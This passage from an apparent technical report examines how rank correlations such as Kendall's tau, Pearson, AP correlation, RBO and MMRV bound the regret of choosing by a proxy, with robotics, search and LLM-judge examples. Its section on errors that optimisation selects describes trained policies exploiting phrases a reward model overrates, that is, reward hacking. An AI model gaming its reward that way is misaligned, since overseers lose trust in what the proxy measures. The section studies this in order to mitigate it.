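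To prove this, suppose that following the proxy loses something in some subset. The subset's best option is then truly better than the proxy's choice, but the proxy doesn't score it higher. They are a pair that the proxy gets wrong, and the regret is the gap in true utility between them, so no subset can lose more than the largest such gap. A subset containing only the two options with that gap loses exactly that much, because the team takes the worse one when it follows the proxy.

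For Proxy 1, the largest reversed gap is between A and E, so the worst possible regret is 40. For Proxy 2, it is between C and J, so the worst is 70. The result also saves calculation, since ten options have 1,013 subsets of two or more but only 45 pairs. When there are several tasks, with a separate choice for each, Viola averages the largest reversed gap from each task.

Viola applied this to SIMPLER, the robot simulator built by Li and colleagues. In one set of tests, researchers had run six policies on four tasks, both in the simulator and on a real robot. Choosing from all six the policy that scored highest in the simulator for each task lost an average of 1.7 percentage points of real success. When the choice was limited to the worst pair for each task, the average loss was 14.2 points.

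The difference can be larger when a team wants one policy for all its tasks. Viola also compared SIMPLER's scores with real trials from AutoEval, a system that tests policies on physical robots without a person running each trial. Choosing the policy with the highest average simulator score lost nothing when all six policies were available, but lost 36 points when the choice was limited to the worst subset. In eight of the 11 published comparisons that Viola examined, the worst subset gave a larger per-task loss than the full set did.

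These are worst cases, and most readers will lose less. If we draw two of our ten options at random and follow the proxy, a more typical case, Proxy 1 loses 4.4 points on average. Proxy 2 loses 18.7, slightly more than the 18.3 lost by tossing a coin. Proxy 2's zero regret on the full list is therefore little evidence of how useful it would be to someone with other options.

### The cost of testing bad options

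Regret@k depends only on the best option in the shortlist, even though the team has to test the others too. At k = 3, Proxy 2 has zero regret, but its shortlist is A, B and J. If these are recommendation policies for a website, some visitors will get J's poor recommendations until the test ends.

Minimising regret@k can mean choosing a risky policy over a safe one. Suppose a team can test two of three policies. Two are known to be worth 50 and 49, and the third is worth 100 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise. Testing the two known policies has an expected regret@2 of 20, because the team misses the third policy when it is worth 100. Replacing the policy worth 49 with the third policy reduces expected regret to zero, but 60% of the time the team will test a worthless policy.

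This does no special harm with datasets like Wang and colleagues', where testing a bad option takes about as much computing time as testing a good one, but it matters more when the tests involve customers or patients. Kiyohara and colleagues illustrate the objection with two ways of estimating policy values. Both have a rank correlation of 0.413 with the true values, the same average squared error and zero regret. But the first underestimates some of the best policies, while the second overestimates some of the worst and so puts worse policies into a shortlist of three.

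They propose a measure based on the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare a portfolio's return with its risk:

SharpeRatio@k = (best@k - baseline) / std@k.

Here best@k is the true utility of the best option on the shortlist. The baseline is the utility of the policy that collected the logged data, which is often the one already in use. Kiyohara and colleagues count this policy among the candidates. The denominator, std@k, is the standard deviation of the true utilities on the shortlist.

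Suppose option F, worth 50, is already in use. At k = 3, Proxy 1 shortlists E, D and C, worth 60, 70 and 80. The best of these beats F by 30, and the standard deviation of the three values is 8.2, so the ratio is 3.7. Proxy 2's best option beats F by 50, but J raises the standard deviation to 40.3, so the ratio is only 1.2. Proxy 1 does better on this measure, although its regret@3 is 20 and Proxy 2's is zero.

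The ratio's weakness is that the standard deviation, its measure of risk, rises with unusually good options as well as unusually bad ones. Replacing C with A in Proxy 1's shortlist makes the shortlist better but lowers the ratio from 3.7 to 2.9. The ratio is also undefined when all the shortlisted options are equally good, as in any shortlist of one.

The baseline can also change which estimator gets the higher ratio. Kiyohara and colleagues compare a cautious estimator, which always underestimates, with one that ranks policies at random. The cautious estimator gets the higher ratio when the current policy is worth 5, neither has an advantage at 10, and the random one gets the higher ratio at 15. They explain that the random estimator is more likely to find a policy that beats a strong current one. But a bad test does more harm when it replaces a good policy, so a hospital might reasonably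 want to be more cautious then.

A simpler check is to look at the true utility of each option on the shortlist, including the worst. SCOPE-RL's *Risk-Return Assessments of OPE via SharpeRatio@k*, the documentation for software that calculates the ratio, plots these values for a simulated control task called Acrobot. One estimator ranks most of the ten policies almost perfectly and is the most accurate on the usual measures, but it greatly overrates one of the worst policies. Another is among the least accurate because it misorders the good policies, but it ranks the worst policy last, so a team could test its top nine without running that one.

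## How much regret a given rank correlation allows

In a single list of options, tau limits how far down the true order the proxy's pick can be, but not how much utility is lost by choosing it.

Suppose the proxy's pick is truly the m-th best of n options. The proxy has put it above m - 1 better options, and it forms a discordant pair with each of them. There are therefore at least m - 1 discordant pairs, so

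tau ≤ 1 - 4(m - 1) / (n(n - 1)).

For the worst option, m equals n and the limit is 1 - 4/n. A proxy reaches this limit if it moves the worst option to first place and leaves the others in the true order. Its tau is 0.60 with ten options and 0.96 with 100, yet anyone who follows it picks the worst option. The same ranking has a Spearman correlation of 1 - 6/(n + 1), which is 0.45 with ten options and 0.94 with 100. No ranking that puts the worst option first can score higher on either coefficient.

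A very low tau doesn't rule out a good pick either. A proxy that puts the best option first and reverses all the others has zero regret and a tau of -1 + 4/n, which is -0.60 for ten options and -0.96 for 100. A less contrived case is a laboratory test that always finds the best of 100 compounds but ranks the other 99 at random. Its tau averages 0.02, well within the range a worthless test would produce by chance.

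When tau is above 1 - 4/n, the proxy's pick can't be the worst of the n options. More generally, with D discordant pairs, the pick can't be lower than place D + 1 in the true order. If a proxy for ten options has a tau of 0.87, it has three discordant pairs, so its pick is at worst the fourth best. With 100 options, even a tau of 0.98 allows 49 discordant pairs, so the pick could be the 50th best.

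The limit is stricter for a shortlist. If the best option among the proxy's top k is truly the m-th best, the proxy ranks all k above the m - 1 better options, which makes k(m - 1) discordant pairs. With 100 options, the five worst can fill a shortlist of five only if tau is 0.81 or lower. At a tau of 0.90, the shortlist must contain at least one of the best 50 options, although the top pick could still be the worst.

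### One tau, many possible losses

Proxy 1 picks E, which ranks fifth of ten by true utility. If the top five options were worth 100, 99, 98, 97 and 96 instead of 100, 90, 80, 70 and 60, tau would still be 0.56, but regret would fall from 40 to 4. If A were worth 100 and the other nine were all worth less than 1, regret would rise above 99.

In that last case, a proxy would lose almost everything even if its only mistake was to swap A and B. Its tau would be 0.96, the highest possible value below 1 for ten options. So in a single list, a reader who doesn't know the utilities can't use any tau below 1 to rule out the largest possible regret.

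A reader who knows the utilities can also work out how common each regret is. With the original utilities, a tau of 0.56 allows a regret anywhere from 0 to 90. Of the 21,670 ways to rank ten options with exactly ten discordant pairs, 8,031 put A first, for a regret of 0, and eight put J first, for a regret of 90. The average regret over all 21,670 rankings is 14, and about 11% have a regret of 40 or more, so a result like Proxy 1's is unlucky but not extremely rare.

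### Worst cases over many tasks

A high enough rank correlation limits the average regret across many tasks when a separate choice is made on each. Viola derives these limits for T tasks with K options each and utilities between 0 and 1, such as success rates.

The simplest limit applies when someone calculates tau within each task and averages the results. Every wrong pick requires at least one discordant pair and loses at most 1, so the average regret can't exceed the average number of discordant pairs per task:

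average regret ≤ (1 - tau) × K(K - 1) / 4.

With ten options, an average Kendall's tau guarantees nothing about regret unless it is above 0.956. At that value, the proxy can misorder one pair per task, which is enough to swap the top two options on every task. With five options, guaranteeing an average regret within five percentage points requires an average tau of at least 0.99.

Many papers instead report a pooled correlation, calculated over all options on all tasks. Ten options on 100 tasks give 1,000 entries and 499,500 pairs. Over 99% of those pairs compare entries from different tasks, but choices are only made between options on the same task. A proxy can therefore have a high pooled tau even if its top-ranked option is a poor one on every task.

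In Viola's worst case, each task has one option worth nearly 1, a runner-up worth almost nothing, and eight others worth slightly less than the runner-up. The proxy puts all 1,000 entries in the true order, except that it moves each task's best option to just below that task's runner-up. It therefore picks the runner-up every time and loses nearly all the available value on all 100 tasks. But the moves create only 5,050 discordant pairs, so the pooled tau is still 0.98.

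No proxy can lose that much with fewer discordant pairs. Viola proves that if a proxy loses nearly everything on M tasks, it has at least M(M + 1)/2 of them, or roughly M²/2. The total number of pairs is roughly (KT)²/2. The discordant share, which is (1 - tau)/2, must therefore be at least about (M/KT)². Solving for M/T, the share of tasks lost, gives

average regret ≤ K × √((1 - tau)/2),

capped at 1. The same bound covers smaller losses on more tasks. The pooled tau is vacuous when 1 - tau is at least 2/K². For Spearman's coefficient, a similar argument gives K times the cube root of (1 - rho)/4, which makes it vacuous when 1 - rho is at least 4/K³.

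### The budget behind a Pearson correlation

A pooled Pearson correlation r depends on the size of the errors as well as the order, so a large loss lowers r even when it comes from a small change in rank. A straight line fitted to predict true utility from the proxy's scores leaves a share 1 - r² of the variance in true utility unexplained. Viola treats this unexplained variance as a limit on the total squared error and considers how much regret errors within that limit can cause.

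Suppose the proxy picks an option whose true utility is g below the best, for a loss of g. It must score that option at least as high as the best one (Viola breaks ties against the proxy). The total squared error is smallest when the proxy scores both options at the midpoint between their true utilities, which gives an error of g/2 on each and a total squared error of g²/2.

Halving a loss therefore cuts its cost to a quarter. A budget of 0.08 can pay for one loss of 0.40 or for four losses of 0.20, which add up to twice as much. The worst case spreads the errors evenly over all T tasks, at a total cost of Tg²/2. For utilities between 0 and 1, the budget is at most KT(1 - r²)/4. Setting the cost equal to the budget gives

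average regret ≤ √(K(1 - r²)/2).

With ten options and an r of 0.99, the formula allows a regret of up to 32 percentage points. Viola's more precise formulas put the true worst case between 27 and 30 points. Halving the bound would require raising r from 0.99 to 0.9975.

For K ≥ 3 options, r can guarantee anything only if 1 - r² is below about 2.92/K. A correlation of 0.9 meets that condition for at most 14 options, and 0.95 for at most 29. The table compares the three pooled coefficients.

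| Pooled coefficient | Vacuous up to, 5 options | Vacuous up to, 10 options | Vacuous up to, 100 options | Needed to keep regret within five points, 5 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kendall's tau | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.9998 | 0.9998 |
| Spearman | 0.968 | 0.996 | 0.999996 | 0.999996 |
| Pearson | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.985 | 0.9995 |

None of the 51 published robotics correlations in Viola's survey meets the standard in the last column. MMRV measures the size of the gaps between items that a proxy ranks in the wrong order, and the bound it gives on regret shrinks in direct proportion to its value.

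These bounds use only the coefficient and the number of options. The full table of true utilities usually gives a tighter limit. In an example with three policies and three tasks, Viola compares two proxies that both have a Pearson correlation of about 0.954 with the real success rates. One loses 6.7 points per task and the other loses 20. The correlation and the number of policies alone would allow a loss of 31 points, but Viola uses the real success rates to show that no proxy with that correlation loses more than 20.

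### The average loss when errors are random

To estimate a typical loss, statisticians often assume that proxy scores and true utilities are jointly normal. This holds if the utilities are normally distributed and the proxy adds independent normal errors to them. In that model, the Pearson correlation r determines both tau and the expected regret.

For tau, take two options at random and look at the difference between their scores and the difference between their utilities. These differences also have a correlation of r. *Robust Estimation of Realized Correlation* (2023), a finance paper, gives a short proof based on the angle whose cosine is r. The chance that the two differences have opposite signs, making the pair discordant, is that angle divided by 180 degrees. It follows that

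tau = (2/π) × arcsin r.

*Bayesian Estimation of Kendall's tau Using a Latent Normal Approach* (2017) credits this relation to Greiner, who published it in 1909. When r is 0.9, the angle is about 26 degrees, so 14% of pairs are discordant and tau is 0.71. *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau* (2010) gives the corresponding large-sample formula for Spearman's coefficient as (6/π) × arcsin(r/2), which is 0.89 for the same r.

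For regret, measure scores and utilities in standard deviations from their means. An option with a score of x then has an expected utility of r times x. The proxy picks the option with the highest score, so the pick's expected utility is r times the expected highest score. Pham (2020), in *Sublinear Maximum Inner Product Search using Concomitants of Extreme Order Statistics*, states the general result, which comes from earlier work by David and Galambos. The truly best option has the same expected maximum without the factor r, so

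expected regret = (1 - r) × expected maximum of n standard normal values,

in standard deviations of true utility. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists the maximum as 1.54 for ten values and 2.51 for 100.

| tau | r | Expected regret, 10 options | Expected regret, 100 options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 | 1.37 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
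| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

At an r of 0.9, a team choosing among 100 options loses a quarter of a standard deviation of true utility on average. The worst of the 100 is typically about five standard deviations below the best.

As tau approaches 1, expected regret falls in proportion to the square of 1 - tau. Halving 1 - tau therefore cuts expected regret to about a quarter, but it lowers the worst-case bound for the pooled tau by only 29%. The number of options also matters much less on average than in the worst case. DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov (2014), in *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions*, give an expected maximum of 3.85 for 10,000 values and 4.86 for a million. With r at 0.9, expected regret is 0.39 for 10,000 values and 0.49 for a million. They also advise against the popular shortcut √(2 log n), which gives 2.80 instead of 2.25 for 50 values and would overstate expected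 regret by about a quarter.

Recovery is the share of the possible gain over a random pick that choosing by the proxy achieves. A random pick has an expected utility of zero on the model's scale, so recovery equals r for any number of options. Viola traces the idea to personnel selection, where Hubert Brogden showed in 1949 that the gain from hiring by test score is proportional to the test's correlation with performance.

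Regret can vary widely from one choice to the next. In the same model, the utility of the chosen option has a variance of at least 1 - r². When r is 0.9, its standard deviation is at least 0.44, compared with an average regret of 0.25 for 100 options. A team that makes thousands of such choices can rely on the average, but any single choice may lose far more utility than that, or none.

### Random errors without the normal model

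Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, prove that if each score is the true utility plus a random error that averages zero, expected regret can't exceed the expected value of the largest error, whatever the distribution of the errors. An inferior option can win only if its error exceeds the best option's error by at least the difference in their true utilities. The regret is therefore at most the largest error minus the best option's error, and the best option's error averages zero.

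They then calculate the largest value that expected error can take for a given total variance. With ten independent errors that each have a standard deviation of 1, the maximum is 2.12, compared with 1.54 if the errors are normal. With 50 errors, the maximum is 4.95 and the normal figure is 2.25, so the maximum becomes less realistic as options are added.

Actual losses can be much smaller still. Viakhirev and colleagues tested this on eight configurations of one language model, which differed in prompt and in how randomly the model chose its words. They treated accuracy on 4,000 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark as the true utility, then repeatedly chose a configuration by its score on a small sample. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the choice lost an average of 0.44 percentage points. The expected largest error was 5.15 points, and the worst case for that variance was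 14.86. When each configuration answered its own eight questions, again 64 in total, the average loss rose to 2.54 points.

The bound is loose because most errors don't change the choice. An error matters only if it exceeds the gap between two leading options. Small errors rarely do, and when they do, the loss is small too. Viola tested this by adding normally distributed errors to nine published tables of real outcomes. Each time the errors halved, the average regret fell by a factor of about 3.2, but the bound implied by the Pearson correlation fell by a factor of only 1.75. That bound was 31 times the actual regret with errors of 0.08 on the 0-to-1 scale, and 180 times with errors of 0.01.

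### Errors that optimisation selects

A fair objection is that the worst cases describe proxies nobody would build. No real simulator would rank 1,000 results perfectly except for placing the best policy on each task just below the runner-up. Viola acknowledges that the bounds cover many sets of scores that no real evaluator would produce. The average-case figures are the better guide for a team choosing among a fixed set of ordinary policies with a simulator whose errors are unrelated to the policies' quality.

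But the errors stop being random when someone searches for options that score well, or trains a policy to produce them. Suppose a reward model ranks 99 ordinary answers perfectly. Training then produces one more answer, which is worse than all the others but contains a phrase the reward model overrates so much that it ranks the answer first. The reward model's tau over the 100 answers is 0.96, but best-of-n picks the worst answer, which is the worst case for a single list.

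*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* compares this kind of failure with what random errors would produce. If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent normal noise, each extra point of proxy score brings, on average,

variance of true reward / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

points of true reward. This fraction is always positive, so true reward should keep rising as the proxy score rises, only more slowly. In the experiments, true reward eventually fell. Gao, Schulman and Hilton concluded that either the noise did not fit those assumptions, as when extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve, or something other than noise was at work.

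Even when the errors are normal, a correlation measured on ordinary options does not describe those left after strong selection. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) considers only the options that score above some threshold on the proxy. As the threshold rises, the correlation between proxy and goal among those options tends to zero. But if the goal varies more than the error does, the goal value of the selected options keeps improving, so a search can still be working well when the correlation among them is low.

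Some researchers use worst cases to guide training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) measures how well the proxy reward correlates with true reward on a base policy's behaviour, and derives a lower bound on the true reward of any new policy. The bound can be useful even when the correlation is weak, because for any positive correlation there is at least one problem in which the policy with the highest lower bound also has the highest true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) estimates the correlation from a sample of situations and actions for which both rewards are known, and calculates the worst expected reward compatible with it. The sample comes from a reference policy, so the estimate may not hold for a policy trained against the proxy, which may behave quite differently.

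## Statistics that weight the top of the list or the size of the error

Kendall's tau counts every reversed pair equally, so a proxy ranking can have a high tau and still lead to a large regret. People who compare search engines often use coefficients that give more weight to errors near the top. Robotics researchers often report a statistic that weights each error by the difference in true utility between the two misranked items.

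### AP correlation

Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, proposed a top-weighted version of tau called AP correlation. The letters stand for average precision, a common score for search results. The calculation goes down the proxy's list one place at a time. For the option in place i, let C(i) be the number of options above it that really are better. Dividing by i - 1 gives the share of the options above it that belong there. AP correlation averages these shares over every place except the first, then rescales the average to run from -1 to 1:

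AP correlation = (2 / (n - 1)) × (sum of C(i)/(i - 1) for i = 2 to n) - 1.

AP correlation is twice the probability that a randomly drawn pair of options is in the right order, minus one. The first option is drawn from all but the proxy's top choice, and the second from those ranked above the first. Tau has the same formula, but both options are drawn from the whole list. Reversing a pair therefore lowers AP correlation in proportion to 1/(i - 1), where i is the proxy's rank for the lower-ranked option. In a list of ten, swapping the first two options lowers it nine times as much as swapping the last two.

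In Proxy 1's list, the options in places 2 to 5 have only worse options above them, so their shares are 0. The options in the last five places have shares of 1. AP correlation is therefore 2 × 5/9 - 1 = 0.11, far below the tau of 0.56. If Proxy 1 had ranked A to E correctly and reversed F to J, tau would still be 0.56, but AP correlation would be 0.72.

Yilmaz and colleagues show that AP correlation and tau are equal in expectation when errors are spread evenly through the list. An AP correlation well below tau usually means that the errors are concentrated near the top. They tested this on TREC, a yearly evaluation in which research groups submit search systems. One way to reduce the work of evaluating the systems is to judge only the documents that at least one system ranked first. For the 1999 systems, this produced a ranking with a tau of 0.73 and an AP correlation of 0.61 against the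 full evaluation. Tau was 0.96 among the ten worst systems but -0.38 among the ten best, which were ranked closer to reverse order than to the correct order.

Another shortcut, which used only the relevant documents found by a single search run, ranked the eleventh-best system first. Its tau was still 0.95, and search researchers often treat a tau above 0.9 as equivalent to the full evaluation. Its AP correlation was 0.86, below that threshold.

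Proxy 2 ranks A and B correctly but has an AP correlation of only 0.04, because every place from the second down contributes equally to the average, and Proxy 2's shares fall steadily from 2/3 in fourth place to 2/9 in last. The coefficient weights errors near the top more heavily, but it does not model readers who stop there.

A proxy can also have a high AP correlation and still lead to the worst possible choice. If it ranks the worst option first, every other option has at least one option wrongly placed above it. The highest possible AP correlation, reached when the rest of the list is in perfect order, is then 0.37 for ten options, 0.90 for 100 and 0.985 for 1,000. The corresponding maximums for tau are 0.60, 0.96 and 0.996, so weighting the top helps most when the list is short.

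The original formula for AP correlation assumes no ties. *The Treatment of Ties in AP Correlation* (2017) extends it to the two situations with ties that tau-a and tau-b cover.

### Weighted tau

Sebastiano Vigna's weighted tau, from *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, gives each pair a weight that depends on both places. If the two options are in places i and j, the weight is

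1/i + 1/j,

and weighted tau is the total weight of the concordant pairs minus that of the discordant pairs, divided by the total weight of all pairs. When there are ties, the divisor changes in the same way as for tau-b. The places can come from the true order. If neither list counts as the reference, the usual method is to calculate the coefficient once with each list's places and average the results.

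In the running example, the pair A and B has a weight of 1.5, A and J have 1.1, and I and J have 0.21. If we multiplied the two terms instead of adding them, A and J would have a weight of 0.1, and swapping the best option with the worst would count for less than swapping B and C. Proxy 1 has a weighted tau of 0.31 and Proxy 2 has 0.24.

Vigna's main test used about four million pages of the English Wikipedia. Closeness and harmonic centrality, two measures of how central a page is, agree almost exactly on 89% of the pages, and their tau is 0.92. But closeness gives very high scores to pages that are nearly cut off from the rest, so the two top-20 lists have no page in common. Closeness ranks Kharqan Rural District first, while harmonic centrality ranks the United States first. Their weighted tau is 0.28. The number of incoming links and PageRank have largely the same top pages, and their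 weighted tau is 0.95, compared with a tau of 0.75. The weighted tau of 0.65 between PageRank and closeness looks wrong, because they have no top-20 page in common either.

The choice of weights has a large effect. When weights fell as 1/place², all the sensible measures of centrality had correlations of 1.00 with each other. When weights fell only logarithmically, the results were almost the same as ordinary tau. This is because weights that fall faster put more of the total on the top few places. In a list of four million pages, the first ten account for about 19% of the total weight if weights fall as 1/place, and 94% if they fall as 1/place².

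### Rank-biased overlap

Search engines seldom return the same documents, so a pair may appear in one list and not in the other. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings*, designed rank-biased overlap, or RBO, for such lists. It compares the sets of options that two lists have in their first d places. If X(d) is the number they share, then

RBO = (1 - p) × (sum of p^(d-1) × X(d)/d for d = 1, 2, 3, ...).

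RBO runs from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. The parameter p describes a reader who starts at the top and, after each result, goes on to the next with probability p. Tan and Clarke (2014), in *A Family of Rank Similarity Measures based on Maximized Effectiveness Difference*, call 0.9 a typical choice. At that value, the reader looks at ten results on average. With p close to zero, the reader looks only at the first result, and RBO depends only on whether the two lists have the same option in first place.

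Webber and colleagues' measure also works when only the beginning of each list is available. The known part gives lower and upper limits on the score, which move closer together as more of each list becomes known. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, warn that software can inflate the score by breaking ties in a fixed order, such as by document number, because the tied documents then appear in the same order in both lists. This is a practical concern when judges use coarse grades, which produce many ties. Corsi and Urbano give a version of the measure that averages over all ways of breaking the ties.

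With p at 0.9, Proxy 1 has an RBO of 0.74 and Proxy 2 has 0.82. (This treats the two lists as agreeing completely beyond the tenth place, since they contain the same ten options.) Proxy 2 has the higher RBO for every value of p because it ranks the first two options correctly. With p at 0.5, where the reader looks at two options on average, Proxy 1 has an RBO of 0.15 and Proxy 2 has 0.89.

Because the weights shrink so quickly, lengthening the list hardly changes the score of a proxy that puts the worst option first. At p = 0.9, that proxy's RBO is at most about 0.74 in a long list. This decay also makes RBO a poor summary of a long list. According to *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, exponential weights are acceptable for short lists and for modelling what a reader sees, but on large data sets they remove nearly all the differences the coefficient should detect.

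### Precision@k and NDCG

Precision@k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. It is suited to a case where someone reads exactly k results and does not care about their order. If we count the k truly best options as relevant, Proxy 1 has a precision@5 of 1, because its first five options are the right ones in reverse, and Proxy 2 has 0.4. Precision@2 is 0 for Proxy 1 and 1 for Proxy 2.

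Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG) accounts for both position and utility. It divides each option's utility by the logarithm of one plus its place, sums the results, and divides that sum by the sum for the true order. Over all ten places, Proxy 1 scores 0.90 and Proxy 2 scores 0.92. Both scores are weaker than they look, because a random order would average 0.83 and a complete reversal would score 0.67. If the calculation stops at the first place, NDCG is a form of normalised regret, equal to the utility of the proxy's pick divided by that of the best option. This is 0.60 for Proxy 1 and 1 for Proxy 2.

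### Mean maximum rank violation

The other way to improve on tau is to count an error by its size. Li and colleagues introduced mean maximum rank violation, or MMRV, to check their robot simulator. For each option i, find every option j that the proxy puts on the wrong side of i, and take the largest difference in true utility between i and any of them. If there are no such options, the value is zero. MMRV is the average of these values over all the options:

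MMRV = (1/n) × (sum over i of the largest |u(i) - u(j)| among the options j that the proxy misorders with i).

When there are several tasks, the calculation compares policies only within a task and also averages over tasks. Lower values are better. A low MMRV means the simulator misorders only policies with similar real success rates, which Li and colleagues consider acceptable. Robotics papers now commonly report MMRV next to a Pearson correlation. *SimFoundry* (2026), which builds simulated scenes for training and testing robots, calls the two measures complementary. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) uses both to compare eight policies' results in a video model with their results on real robots.

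To calculate MMRV for the running example, divide the utilities by 100 so that they lie between 0 and 1. In Proxy 1's list, A's largest reversed gap is 0.40, with E. The largest reversed gaps for B, C, D and E are 0.30, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, and the other five options have none. These sum to 1.60, so the mean over the ten options, the MMRV, is 0.16. Proxy 2 reverses C and J, which are 0.70 apart, and many pairs with smaller gaps. Its MMRV is 0.44.

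### Why MMRV limits regret in proportion

Suppose a proxy's pick has a regret of g. The proxy has put the pick above the best option, so the two form a reversed pair with a gap of g. The best option's value in the MMRV calculation is therefore at least g. If the pick is the only option with the top score, its own value is at least g too. With K options on the task, those two values alone make MMRV at least 2g/K, so

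regret ≤ K × MMRV / 2.

If several options share the top score, the team may choose a worse one without any strict reversal. A tie counts against only one of its two options, so the limit doubles to K × MMRV. Both limits hold for the average over many tasks, because regret and MMRV average in the same way. Viola proves that neither limit can be tightened using only the MMRV and the number of options.

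A proxy whose only mistake is to swap A and B has an MMRV of 0.02. The limit on the loss is then 10 × 0.02/2 = 0.10, which equals the team's actual loss. Proxy 1's MMRV of 0.16 gives a limit of 0.80, twice the actual loss of 0.40. Proxy 2's MMRV of 0.44 gives a limit above 1, which is uninformative, although the actual loss is zero.

Any report of an MMRV has to include the number of options. If we added ten very poor options that Proxy 1 ranked correctly at the bottom, its MMRV would fall from 0.16 to 0.08, but the team would lose just as much. The limit would stay at 0.80 because K doubles as the MMRV halves. A reader who saw only the lower MMRV might conclude that the proxy had improved.

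In the three-policy example from the previous section, two proxies with almost the same Pearson correlation lost 6.7 and 20 points per task. MMRV distinguishes them, with values of 0.044 and 0.133, and multiplying each by 3/2 gives exactly those losses. Among published robotics comparisons, Viola found 47 that reported both statistics. MMRV gave the tighter limit on regret in 32 of them and Pearson in four. But of the 48 that reported an MMRV, only seven had one low enough to guarantee a regret within five points. With five policies and no ties for first place, that guarantee requires an MMRV of 0.02 or less. Even a perfect MMRV does not guarantee that the policy with the best average score across tasks is the best overall.

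### What happens as errors shrink

The difference between MMRV and Pearson grows as a proxy improves. Suppose each score is the true utility plus an independent normal error with standard deviation σ, and the gaps between options vary in size. If σ is halved, about half as many pairs are close enough to swap, and those that do swap are about half as far apart. The average reversed gap therefore falls to about a quarter, and so does the limit that MMRV places on regret, which shrinks roughly in proportion to σ².

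The Pearson limit is proportional to the square root of 1 - r². Halving σ cuts the error variance, and with it 1 - r², to about a quarter, so the limit shrinks only to about half, roughly in proportion to σ.

Our ten options show an even larger difference, because no two of them are closer than 0.10. With σ at 0.05, neighbours swap about 8% of the time, the simple Pearson limit is about 38 points, the MMRV limit averages about 7, and the expected regret is under 1. With σ at 0.025, neighbours swap only 0.2% of the time and the MMRV limit averages about 0.2, but the Pearson limit is still 19 points. In Viola's simulations, described in the previous section, each halving of the errors divided the MMRV limit by about 2.8, nearly as much as it divided regret. The MMRV limit remained between 4.6 and 6.5 times the actual regret.

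### Four rankings compared

Two more rankings of the ten options help distinguish these statistics. Both keep the true order except for one option. In the first, J, the worst option, moves to first place, and in the second, A, the best option, moves to last place. Choosing the top option loses 0.90 under the first ranking but only 0.10 under the second, where the top option is B.

| | Proxy 1 | Proxy 2 | J moved to first | A moved to last |
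|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Kendall's tau | 0.56 | -0.24 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| AP correlation | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| Weighted tau | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| RBO, p = 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| NDCG, all places | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| MMRV (lower is better) | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

AP correlation, weighted tau and MMRV all score Proxy 1 above Proxy 2, as tau does, even though Proxy 1 picks the worse option. RBO and NDCG score Proxy 2 higher. But RBO also gives a better score to the ranking that picks J than to Proxy 1, which picks E, and NDCG gives its best score to the ranking that misses A. No statistic in the table puts the four rankings in order of regret. Each depends on the whole list, while regret depends only on the first choice, so a good result on any of them is no substitute for calculating the regret of the choice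 a team will make.

The alternatives to tau are still useful. AP correlation can distinguish errors at the top of a list from the same errors at the bottom. It also separates the last two columns if the calculation goes down the proxy's list. Going down the true list would swap the 0.37 and the 0.78, and the symmetric version, which averages the two directions, gives 0.57 for both. MMRV is in units of utility, and its limit on regret holds for every subset of the published options, which helps people who will choose from only some of them.

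When the decision is known in advance, researchers can score the decision itself. Pham Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, study driving systems that can run a more compute-intensive object detector on only some camera frames. Running it sometimes makes the driving decision worse, for instance when it reports an obstacle that isn't there. They prove that a score picks the best frames for every compute budget only if it ranks the helpful frames by how much they help and puts the harmful ones last. The order among the harmful frames makes no difference, though it would change a rank correlation. They therefore measure how much each selection method reduces driving errors, as a share of the best possible reduction for the same budget. When they chose among four simple methods by how many missed objects each recovered, instead of by its effect on driving, driving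 errors fell by an average of 7.4 percentage points less, as a share of the errors made when the less intensive detector handles every frame. Most of the difference came from one data set, in tests that supplied the true positions of detected objects.

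## One coefficient for many prompts or tasks

People usually check a proxy on many prompts or tasks and report a single correlation. There are two ways to compute it, and they can give completely different results. A pooled correlation treats all the options on all the tasks as one list, while a within-task correlation compares each option only with others on the same task, then averages over the tasks.

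Suppose a judge scores two answers to an easy prompt, worth 0.90 and 0.80, and two answers to a hard prompt, worth 0.30 and 0.20. It gives them 0.80, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.30. The pooled Pearson correlation is 0.95, because the judge scores both answers to the easy prompt above both answers to the hard one. But within each prompt it scores the worse answer higher, so the within-prompt correlation is -1, and picking the answer it scores highest for each prompt is worse than picking at random.

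Viola found a milder case in AgentRewardBench, which compares automatic graders of web agents with human experts. A rule-based checker scored four agents on four benchmarks, and its scores have a pooled correlation of 0.931 with the experts' success rates. The correlation would be at least as high if the checker had given all four agents the same score on each benchmark, equal to their average success rate there. Using the real checker to choose an agent for each benchmark lost 7.1 percentage points on average, with ties broken against the checker. Using the agent with the best overall average on every benchmark would have lost only 0.9 points.

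Viola compares such results to John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts. Finley was right 96.6% of the time, but his critics noted that he would have been right 98.2% of the time if he had never predicted a tornado.

### The part of a score that a choice uses

Landesberg splits each of a judge's scores into two parts:

score = average score for the prompt + the answer's deviation from that average.

The reference measure splits in the same way. All answers to a prompt share its average, so a choice among them depends only on the deviations. If a judge added ten points to every answer to one prompt, it would still pick the same answer, but its pooled correlation would change.

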